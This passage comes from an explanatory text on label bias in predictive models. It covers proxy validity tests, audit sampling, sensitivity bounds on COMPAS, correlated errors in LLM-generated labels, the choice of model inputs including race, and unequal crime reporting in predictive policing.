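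The model passed for gender, which it predicted worst of the four outcomes for 46% of applicants and best for only 2%. It did not pass for race, which it predicted best for 91%. Coston also tested a model trained to keep race out of its internal representation of the applicants. This reduced the correlation with race to 0.10, lower than for any of the three academic outcomes, but the model still did not pass.

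Part of the result for race may come from how few applicants were not white. If the score were pure noise, Platt scaling would give every applicant the overall rates, 93% for being white and 50% for having above-median grades. The average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so noise would seem to predict race better. Coston presents the calibration step as a safeguard against differences in base rates, but log loss still depends on the base rate after calibration. A fairer comparison would measure how far the score lowers each loss below the loss that noise would give.

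Besides the test, the simple model's AUROC also supports the concern about it. AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the academic outcomes. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker.

In a second example, Coston tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed for age. It also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against Holm's threshold of 0.025. If race had been the only impermissible outcome tested, the threshold would have been 0.05 and the score would have passed. Analysts therefore need to choose which models and outcomes to test before they see any results.

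A failed test is inconclusive because the method limits only the chance of a false pass. A valid score can fail when the sample is too small to detect a real difference. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the score still fails, reconsidering the choice of target and proxy. Adjusting the model until it passes would undermine the test.

A pass is evidence that the score predicts the permissible outcome better than one particular alternative, but it does not prove that the score is valid. Even if COMPAS had passed the test for race, re-arrest could still have been a poor measure of crime. The test cannot detect whether police record more offences in some neighbourhoods, because that distortion is in the permissible outcome itself. The COMPAS data also cover only people whom courts released, although courts would use the score for everyone.

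### Measuring the target on an audit sample

An audit sample is a small set of cases on which a team collects the target itself, or a much better measure of it. This might mean a blood test for people without a diagnosis, or an expert review of files that a clerk coded quickly. If n randomly chosen cases have a rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 cases and a rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For the difference between two groups of 400 cases each, it is 5.5 points, because the errors of both estimates contribute. Halving these margins would take four times as many cases.

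In the two-group example, the records could not show whether group B had fewer events or only worse reporting. If it had fewer events, the true rates differ by 10 percentage points; otherwise they are equal. An audit of 400 cases per group would usually tell these possibilities apart, but it could not reliably detect a difference of 2 points.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of a collection of texts. A percentage is only a rough guide, because precision depends mainly on the number of audited cases. Five percent of 2,000 texts is 100, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points when the rate being estimated is 20%. Five percent of a million texts is 50,000, far more than most audits need.

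The team should draw the sample at random from everyone the model will score, including cases it did not flag. It can sample some kinds of cases more heavily if it records the sampling rates and weights the results to match. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find the target in 120 of the flagged cases (60%) and 20 of the unflagged ones (10%). The unweighted rate is 35%, but the weighted estimate for all 10,000 cases is 600 + 900 = 1,500 events, or 15%. Checking only flagged cases would have missed the estimated 900 events among unflagged cases. The estimate of 900 has a wide 95% interval, about 530 to 1,270, because each unflagged case in the audit represents 45 cases.

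Two reviewers should apply the same written rule without seeing the model's score. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a reader coded job postings as remote or not, with and without the salary visible. The slope between the coding and pay was about three times as steep when the salary was visible, although the evidence for the difference was not conclusive.

Meta's proxymate framework sets out the checks a team can run once it knows the target's value for some cases. Darmon and colleagues first check whether those cases represent the population. A queue of posts awaiting human review, for example, over-represents posts that a filter has flagged. Weighting can correct moderate differences, but in a test of a scam classifier the difference was too large for weighting to correct fully.

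The next check is whether the proxy tracks the target case by case. A team can recalibrate a proxy whose values are too high or too low, but has to replace one that ranks cases badly. Darmon and colleagues then compare the overall conclusions from the proxy and the target. A noisy proxy may still give the right average, but even a proxy that is right on average can mislead an experiment if its errors differ between the treatment and control groups. Finally, they test whether the relationship between proxy and target holds in other periods, places or experiments. A team can run the checks separately for each subgroup, and should correct a proxy only where the checks reveal a problem, since correcting an adequate one adds error. Because of these checks, a team at Meta did not use a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

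An audit can estimate the target's rate in each group, the error rates of the records and the calibration of the scores, but people still have to decide what the target should be. If many of the people selected for the audit refuse to take part, selection can also bias its estimates.

### How much hidden error would change the conclusion

Without an audit, a team can still ask how many unrecorded events it would take to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal justice, where a person may reoffend without being arrested. They vary α, the share of all people in a group who do so, and calculate the best and worst possible values of each performance measure.

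Suppose police re-arrest 400 people in a group of 1,000, and the model had flagged 200 of those 400 and 150 of the other 600. If 50 of the 600 with no new arrest did reoffend, α is 5%, and the true error rates depend on how many of those 50 the model flagged.

| | Records taken as true | All 50 were flagged | None of the 50 were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders flagged (false positive rate) | 25% | 18% | 27% |
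| Offenders not flagged (false negative rate) | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 57% | 71% | 57% |

Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed no false arrests and hidden reoffenders only among white defendants, so α is the extra under-recording in that group, but they also extend the method to cases where police miss offences in both groups. The observed AUROC for white defendants was about 0.69. If α were 5%, the true value could lie between 0.63 and 0.76, and if α were 12%, between 0.51 and 0.84.

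Calibration was fragile too. COMPAS had passed a standard test of whether people with the same score had similar re-arrest rates regardless of race. Tested on reoffending instead, it could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, meaning they had reoffended without being re-arrested. At 7%, it might fail however the hidden reoffenders were distributed across the scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers prevented such concentration, it took 30.

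A finding of bias can be fragile for the same reason. A model seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders in sentencing data from Pennsylvania. The overestimate would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, which is 6.9% of all white reoffenders under that assumption.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether COMPAS has unequal error rates only because Black defendants have a higher re-arrest rate, as some people argue. They set α to 12%, which makes the true reoffending rates equal. For most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders across the scores, the gaps in error rates grew.

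The widest bounds assume that all the hidden reoffenders have the highest or the lowest scores. This is unlikely, but the arrest data alone cannot rule it out. Outside evidence can narrow the range. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal enforcement plays little part in arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested. A plausible α is therefore smaller for a score that predicts violent arrests than for one that predicts drug arrests.

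### When a calibration check on the proxy carries over to the target

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine what a check on the proxy implies about the target. They focus on sufficiency, the test of calibration by group that the cost algorithm passed for spending and failed for illness. What the test implies depends on whether the target causes the proxy, as an illness causes a diagnosis, or the proxy causes the target, as high blood pressure causes strokes, and on whether that causal link is the same in every group.

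| Relationship | If the check on the proxy passes | If the check on the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target causes proxy, same link in each group | The target passes only if the proxy is informative enough | The target fails too |
| Target causes proxy, link differs by group | The target fails, under further assumptions | No conclusion |
| Proxy causes target, same link in each group | The target passes too | The target fails, under further assumptions |

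In the two-group example, a model can fail a check against the records even though it treats the groups correctly. Suppose it gives everyone the true risk of 20%. If 80% of outcomes are reported in one group and 40% in the other, the model fails because people with the same score have different recorded rates. It passes if 60% are reported in both groups.

A team that reacts to the false alarm might train a separate model for each group until both match the records, which would build the unequal reporting into the scores. Mhasawade and colleagues recommend comparing several proxies, because a model's failure on an unbiased proxy can reveal a problem that a biased one hides. The team still has to use its knowledge of how the records arise to decide which proxy is unbiased.

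### Labels written by language models

Researchers increasingly use large language models to label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. Such a label is itself a proxy, and its errors can bias results even when accuracy is high. In an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model rates one of two equal-sized groups 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low. Its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 4 points. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that models make different errors, so the choice of model can change the size and even the direction of the bias.

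Taking a majority vote of several models works badly if they make the same mistakes. *JABER* (2026) notes that judges built on the same model family, training data or prompts tend to err together, so ten of their judgments may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how the models' errors are related, the models' answers alone are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, however many models answer.

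Outside evidence on accuracy restores some information. Suppose a validation study shows that a model detects at least a share a of the true cases and correctly clears at least a share b of the others. If the model labels a share w of all texts as positive, Chen and colleagues show that the true rate θ must satisfy:

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For w = 30%, a = 80% and b = 90%, the true rate is between 22% and 37.5%. With several models, it helps to keep a record of which model gave which answer. In a toxicity example with three models, this roughly halved the width of the range compared with keeping only the number of votes.

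Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, get a single estimate instead of a range by making a stronger assumption. They assume that the models' errors are independent of each other among texts with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length and difficulty. Three yes-or-no labels per text, each from a different model, are then enough. The labels can form eight patterns, whose shares provide seven independent numbers because they sum to one. That is enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are the true rate and two error rates for each model. Two labels would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

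Three labels provide only enough numbers to estimate the unknowns, so none are left to test the independence assumption. Four labels provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the remaining six can be used to check whether the model fits. Passing this check does not prove independence. Egami and Shin advise using different model families, treating related models as one source, and adding labels from people who have not seen the other labels.

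In a simulation based on political advertisements, where the errors were independent by design, the new method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels did so 1.8% of the time. A test on 1,412 real complaints about Chinese officials was harder because nobody knew whether the errors were independent. Expert labels for all the complaints gave a coefficient of −1.04, one model's labels gave between −1.87 and −0.39 depending on the model, and the new method gave −0.84. In repeated resampling, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, which is much better than ignoring the errors but means the intervals were too narrow.

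A model's errors can also bias an estimate when they are related to the outcome under study. Farahat used a language model to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and then estimated how much more they paid. The model rarely flagged a job wrongly, so checking the flagged postings would have shown high precision. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. They tended to have long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and better-paid jobs had longer postings. As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9% instead of 15%.

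Labelling more postings would not have helped. In 200 resamples of the data, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected estimate. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared. Methods that correct for a model's error rates but assume the errors are unrelated to pay would therefore leave much of the bias.

An audit sample avoids that assumption. In the simplest version, the analyst averages the model's labels over all the texts and adds the average difference between the expert and model labels in the audit. If the model marks 30% of all texts as complaints, and in a random audit the experts mark 34% and the model marks 29%, the corrected rate is 35%. The correction is valid whatever causes the model's errors, as long as the experts are right and the sample is random or has known sampling rates. Egami and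 Shin show that the same idea works for regression coefficients and can be combined with several imperfect labels. In the test on Chinese complaints, the intervals from a version with 500 expert labels contained the full expert result 98% of the time.

Sometimes experts cannot supply a true label because a text is ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes reporting the results under every defensible reading. If 300 of 1,000 posts are clearly hostile, 600 are clearly not and 100 could be either, the share of hostile posts is between 30% and 40%.

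## Choosing the model's inputs when the label is a proxy

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input to a model can do harm when the label is a proxy. The usual advice is to include every available input because, with enough data, a good fitting procedure relies on the inputs that help and gives the others little weight. But the procedure favors inputs that help to predict the label. An input that predicts which events get recorded will therefore look useful, even if it has nothing to do with which events happen.

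The simplest case is the two-group example, in which both groups have a true risk of 20% but 80% of events are reported in group A and 40% in group B. A model without group membership as an input gives all 2,000 people a score of 12%, the overall recorded rate, and flags everyone at a threshold of 10%. Adding group membership changes the scores to 16% for group A and 8% for group B, so group B is no longer flagged. The Brier score against the records improves from 0.106 to 0.104, but against the true events it worsens from 0.166 to 0.168.

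### Two people with the same arrest record

An extra input can also make a model rank people in the wrong order. Suppose people's offending rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, which is a skewed curve with an average of 2 offences per period. Each person offends at random, at a rate that stays the same from one period to the next. Where someone lives has no effect on offending, but police make an arrest for 50% of offences in one area and 25% in another.

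Two people, one from each area, each had two arrests in the last period. For someone with k past arrests and a chance p of arrest per offence, the expected number of future offences is (2 + k)/(1 + p), and the expected number of future arrests is p times that.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
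| Expected future arrests | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Expected future offences | 2.67 | 3.20 |

Police catch half of the offences in the heavily policed area, so the person with two arrests there has probably offended less than the person with two arrests in the other area, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model given the area as an input therefore predicts arrests better but ranks the two people in the wrong order on offending. If half the population lives in each area, a model given only past arrests predicts 1.15 future arrests for both people. Ranking them equally is also wrong, but it is a smaller error than reversing their order.

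### When to leave an input out

Let X be the inputs that the model keeps and Z the input in question. The simple model predicts the proxy from X alone, Ŷ(X) = E[Y | X], and the complex model uses both, Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y | X, Z]. The theorem compares their average squared errors on the target:

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y*)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y*)²] = {E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X,Z)]} − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y* | X)]

The term in curly brackets is the variation in the proxy that Z helps to explain, which is never negative. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the complex model also have higher values of the target. If they tend to have lower values, or if there is no relationship, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the complex model does no better, and it does worse if the two models differ at all.

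Among people with two past arrests in the example, the bracketed term is 0.064 and the covariance is −0.064, so the complex model's squared error on offending is larger by 0.064 + 0.128, or about 0.19.

A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single input. It assumes that the complex model is linear in Z, meaning that Z adds a fixed amount cZ to every prediction. The developer should leave Z out if, given the other inputs, its average covariance with the target is zero or has the opposite sign to its covariance with the proxy:

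sign E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)] = −sign E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]

The usual advice is right when the proxy differs from the target only by added noise that is independent of all the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in this case, an extra input never increases the expected squared error on the target. An extra input can increase that error when the proxy differs from the target systematically.

They also use a linear model of policing to show where the opposite signs come from. In this model, α is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and δ measures how far behaviour persists over time. If neighbourhood does not affect behaviour, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, is −αγδ. The opposite signs therefore arise only when all three effects are present. If behaviour did not persist, for example, past offending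 would provide no information about future offending, and neighbourhood would be irrelevant to the target.

### Evidence from arrests and health records

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Both of their models predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. The complex model also knew whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. Nobody had data on actual offending, so the researchers simulated it, with this probability for each person:

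P(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

The inverse logit function turns any number into a probability. Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing district and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets how offending differs between districts among people of the same age and record. The researchers varied ρ from −2 to 2. At ρ = −1, the odds of offending in a high-policing district are about 37% of the odds elsewhere.

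The simple model had the higher AUROC on simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. Because the researchers chose ρ, the study shows which decision about the input suits each assumption, but not which assumption fits the county. They cite research in Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone data to measure speeding and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. These findings support the link from place to arrest, but they don't rule out an effect of place on behaviour, which matters just as much for the decision.

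The second study had a measure of the target. It used the released version of the health data from the cost study, which replaces patients' real values with synthetic ones that approximately preserve the relationships between variables. Both models predicted the next year's medical costs. The complex model had 150 inputs, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple model kept only the 128 inputs on current health. The researchers then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year.

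The simple model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places, and it also selected more Black patients. This is stronger evidence than the arrest simulation, because the researchers did not choose how need relates to the inputs. However, they removed past costs and demographics together, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of the 22 inputs made the selection worse. The count of chronic conditions is also a recorded measure, and it has the same weaknesses as when it was used as a label.

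### When place affects behaviour

A developer can estimate the relationship between Z and the proxy from the records, but the relationship between Z and the target has to come from elsewhere. In the neighbourhood example, the answer depends on assuming that place has no effect on offending. Suppose instead that residents of the heavily policed area commit 4 offences on average, compared with 2 in the other area. The person there with two past arrests now has 4.00 expected future offences and 2.00 expected arrests, compared with 3.20 offences and 0.80 arrests for the other person. A model that includes the area now ranks the two people correctly, although it exaggerates the difference between them.

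If the distribution has the same shape in both areas, including the area as an input starts to improve the ranking when the average in the heavily policed area reaches 2.67, a third above the average in the other area. Between 2.67 and 3.5, including it improves the ranking but increases the squared error, because the predicted gap in arrests is much larger than the gap in offending. Meeting the opposite-signs rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary for leaving an input out. A programme that selects people from the top of a list should test the ranking as well as the squared error.

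An input that is misleading in a model of the proxy can be valuable in another model. If the team knows the arrest probability in each area, it can recover a person's expected offences by dividing their expected arrests by that probability (1.33/0.5 = 2.67 in the heavily policed area and 0.80/0.25 = 3.20 in the other), which requires knowing the person's area. A model trained directly on offending would also use the area, and would give the person in the heavily policed area the lower score, because two arrests suggest fewer offences where policing is heavier. Leaving the area out is a second-best choice for a team that has neither a better label nor a measurement model.

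Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that a team building a model collect the target for a subset of cases, even if there are too few to train on. The team can train the simple and complex models on the proxy, then compare them on this subset. If nobody can observe the target, the team can simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the arrest study. If an input improves predictions under only some of these assumptions, someone who knows how the records are produced needs to justify including it. The researchers advise the most caution with inputs that don't seem directly relevant to the risk, since these often add little to predictions of the target.

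### Inputs that reveal the group indirectly

Deleting a column may not remove its information. The cost algorithm reproduced the racial gap in spending without using race. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar effect in medical images. The researchers relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative and trained disease classifiers on the altered labels. The classifiers showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy on correct labels when group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUROC below 0.9). The missing diagnoses were then a small share of all the data, and the model could learn the right pattern from the other group. The loss of accuracy for the mislabelled group grew as the group became easier to identify.

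Text can reveal a person's gender even when gender is not a separate input. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average that they varied from 0 to 2.5 points. One model predicted these labels from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. The embeddings did not include gender as a separate input, but gender could be predicted from them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996.

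The researchers measured how much of the bias the model passed on by changing names, pronouns and similar cues to make the same application seem to come from a man or a woman. The injected bias should add 2b times 0.91 to the difference between the two predictions, where 0.91 is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male. At b = 1, this is 1.8 of the 2 points between the groups. At b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%. Removing the obvious cues before computing the embeddings helped only partly, because the redacted text still predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.813.

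Isley and colleagues note that the 2024 theorem gives no method for finding the inputs to drop, so they start from the inputs worth keeping. They worked with admissions staff to write 396 criteria, covering matters such as coursework, grades, work experience and recommendation letters, and used a language model to score every application on each one. These scores predicted gender weakly (0.617). Adding the embeddings to a model based on the criteria lowered its error on the biased labels but raised its error on the original scores. The model that used only the criteria also selected the group that was most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

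The study's design favoured this method in two ways. The injected bias depended only on gender, which the criteria contain little information about, and the original scores came from officers who judged applicants on much the same criteria. When the researchers instead simulated a bias towards degrees in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the admitted class declined as the bias grew. The criteria included those degrees, so the model could learn to reward them. Restricting the inputs cannot correct a label that gives too much weight to a legitimate input.

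### Race as an input

Many medical risk models use race, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that clinicians should use any input with predictive power, including race. They prove that when a clinician chooses between two treatments, more information cannot make patients worse off on average. Suppose half of the patients have a 5% risk of an illness, the other half have a 15% risk, and preventive treatment is worthwhile above 12%. A model that cannot tell the halves apart gives everyone a risk of 10%, so nobody gets treated. With an input that distinguishes them, the higher-risk half would be treated and would benefit. If both risks were on the same side of the threshold, the extra input would not change anyone's treatment.

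This does not contradict the theorem, because Manski and colleagues assume that the clinician knows the true probabilities and that the outcome measures health accurately. They explicitly rule out a proxy like the one in the cost study. The case for using all the information can fail when the model predicts a proxy, as it does in the two-group example, where adding group membership to a model of the records takes the flag away from group B. Group membership helps there only if the team also knows the reporting rates and can correct the scores, as with the arrest probabilities.

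The direction of the suspected error in the proxy is sometimes enough to decide whether to include an input. In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) report a 14-expert panel's warning that including race can make label bias worse by predicting a spurious difference more accurately. But they also point out that doctors tend to underdiagnose disease in disadvantaged groups, and that Black patients in the United States still have higher recorded rates of diabetes and some cancers. Missed diagnoses would hide part of such a difference, so they cannot explain it. Race is then related to the proxy and the target in the same direction, and the opposite-signs rule gives no reason to drop it.

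Including race can also help a model allow for poor data in another input. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants, who more often did not know their family history. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, raised the proportion of Black participants in the half with the higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The overall AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613.

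Zink and colleagues took their label from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and their result held under other definitions of the outcome. They warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. Hospital admission is a riskier label because it records a clinician's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* finds that including race may lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups, and suggests that race may be better suited to auditing a model than to making predictions.

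Some objections to using race do not depend on accuracy. In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, Jones and Cerdeña, two critics of the argument by Manski and colleagues, object that the practice lends legitimacy to the concept of race. Manski and Mullahy reply that race will be needed only until researchers can measure the underlying causes, such as exposure to pollution. Better measures would also help with label bias, as long as they capture causes of the illness rather than causes of its diagnosis. Neighbourhood may affect both illness, through pollution, and diagnosis, through whether people see a doctor.

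Leaving race out of a model matters more for some decisions than for others. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, compared diabetes models with and without race on about 18,000 people. Their label included blood test results, so it did not depend only on diagnosis. The two models made the same screening recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening has little net benefit. Under a simplified measure of net benefit, including race improved the overall result by only 0.2%. The effect can be larger when places are limited. In an example from Ladin and colleagues, a diabetes prevention programme takes the quarter of prediabetic patients with the highest predicted risk. Black patients make up 31% of that group without race in the model and 51% with it.

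## Estimating and correcting unequal reporting

When the only errors are missed events, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting rate, so one series of records is not enough to work out either rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* for residents' reports of city problems such as fallen trees. A longer series does not solve this, because a rise from 80 to 100 records a year could mean more events or better reporting.

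A team therefore needs information from outside the series about at least one of the two factors.

| Information | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of victims or patients | Events that people never reported | Few respondents per area; faulty memory |
| Second record system | Events that the first system missed | Some events are in neither |
| Duplicate reports of one event | How quickly reports arrive once an event exists | Needs several independent witnesses |
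| Reports from neighbouring areas | Where an unreported event is likely | Needs events that cluster in space |
| Sensors | Events that no person has to notice | Cover only the places that have them |
| Audit sample | The target itself for some cases | Cost |

A second record system is often the cheapest of these. *Modelling underreported Spatio-temporal Crime Events* (2023) uses two sets of crime records from Bogotá, merged with duplicates removed, and treats the result as all crime. The merged list omits crimes that neither system recorded, but the overlap between the two sets can help estimate how many there are. Suppose one list has 600 crimes, the other has 400, and 240 are on both. The second list contains 40% of the crimes on the first. If the lists are independent, it also contains 40% of all crimes, so the estimated total is 400/0.4 = 1,000, compared with 760 on the merged list. If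 serious crimes tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is larger and the estimate will be too low.

### Arrests as a record of offending

Many courts use risk scores that predict re-arrest. Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as the least biased records available, because police have less discretion over them than over arrests for drug or traffic offences. The racial mix of people arrested for violence also roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in national surveys.

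*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this view using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each listed as Black or White. Because the records describe the offender even when nobody was arrested, the researchers could calculate how often an incident led to an arrest.

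| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For these crimes, arrest records understate offending by Black people relative to White people, the opposite of the pattern for drug crime. Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, which helps produce a statewide gap in arrest rates of 20 percentage points. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

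These differences would carry over into a risk score. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each city commit one more simple assault that the police hear about. About 16% of the defendants in Nashville would be re-arrested, but only 8% in Memphis. A model trained on both cities would rate people who resemble Memphis defendants as safer. Past arrests, a common input, would also understate the earlier offenses of people in Memphis.

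A single correction factor for race would not solve this. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, the remaining association between the offender's race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. For simple assaults with White victims, White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, while the reverse was true when the victims were Black. They suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Some agencies may also leave incidents without an arrest out of their files. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

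A team also cannot simply divide re-arrest rates by the arrest rates in the table. The files contain only incidents known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The files also don't identify offenders, so they cannot show how many offences each person committed before an arrest. That number matters because a risk score usually predicts whether someone will be arrested at least once over a period such as two years. If each offence independently has a 26% chance of leading to arrest, the rate in Memphis, a person who commits four offences has a 70% chance of being arrested at least once. At Nashville's rate of 54%, the chance is 96%. The size of the correction therefore depends on how often people reoffend, which is part of what the team is trying to find out.

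### Victims' reports and predicted hot spots in Bogotá

Some police forces use models to predict where crime will occur, then send patrols to the places where the models predict the most crime, called hot spots. Vendors have responded to concerns about biased arrests by pointing out that their systems use victims' reports instead. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when victims report a larger share of crimes in some districts than in others.

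They used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and, if so, whether they had reported it. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime. Multiplying the two rates gives the percentage of residents who were victims and reported the crime.

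| District | Victims per 100 residents | Share of victims who reported | Reporting victims per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18 | 13% | 2.3 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Kennedy | 13 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Puente Aranda | 14 | 32% | 4.5 |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, but police reports alone would make it look safer than Kennedy.

The researchers then simulated six years of crime. Their model resembled the one published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest US vendors, and has its roots in the study of earthquakes. Each place has a background rate of crime, and each crime temporarily raises the rate nearby:

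rate(place, time) = background(place) + Σ effect of each earlier crime

The effect of a crime fades with distance and time. The researchers adjusted the number of crimes in each district to match its population and victimisation rate, then kept each crime in the reported data with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. For each of 189 days, both models picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. The researchers ran the whole simulation 50 times.

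The model trained on all crimes placed about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes placed, on average, only 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy, which is 3.3 too many cells a day. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The models had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes, so a poor choice of model cannot explain these errors. A simple moving average of past crimes in each cell misplaced hot spots in a similar way.

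Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the cells identified as hot spots within a district were often the wrong ones. When only 13% of crimes reach the police, a cell with ten crimes has a 25% chance of having no reports. Its neighbour might have two reports by luck. Dividing by 0.13 raises the neighbour's estimate to 15 crimes but leaves the first cell's estimate at zero. Correcting individual cells would require a reporting rate for each one, and no survey is large enough to provide that.

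Even the district rates are uncertain, because they are based only on the survey respondents who were victims. If the 10,000 respondents were spread evenly over the districts, about 95 of those in Usaquén would be victims, and the 95% interval around the district's 13% reporting rate would run from about 6% to 20%, or from 16 crimes per report to 5. Surveys also usually record where victims live, while a patrol plan depends on where the crimes happened.

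The Bogotá results are simulated, so they show how far unequal reporting could displace patrols, not how far it did in any real system. They also don't simply follow district wealth. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest districts, although it includes some poor neighbourhoods, and Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also has a below-average reporting rate of 17%.

### Whether victims' reports are safer than arrests

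PredPol stated that it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, and the former owner of HunchLab, another system, said that HunchLab's crime data came from victims. Leaving out arrest data has an advantage, because arrests depend more than victims' reports on where police patrol. If more patrols lead to more arrests in an area, a model that uses arrest data can rate that area as more dangerous.

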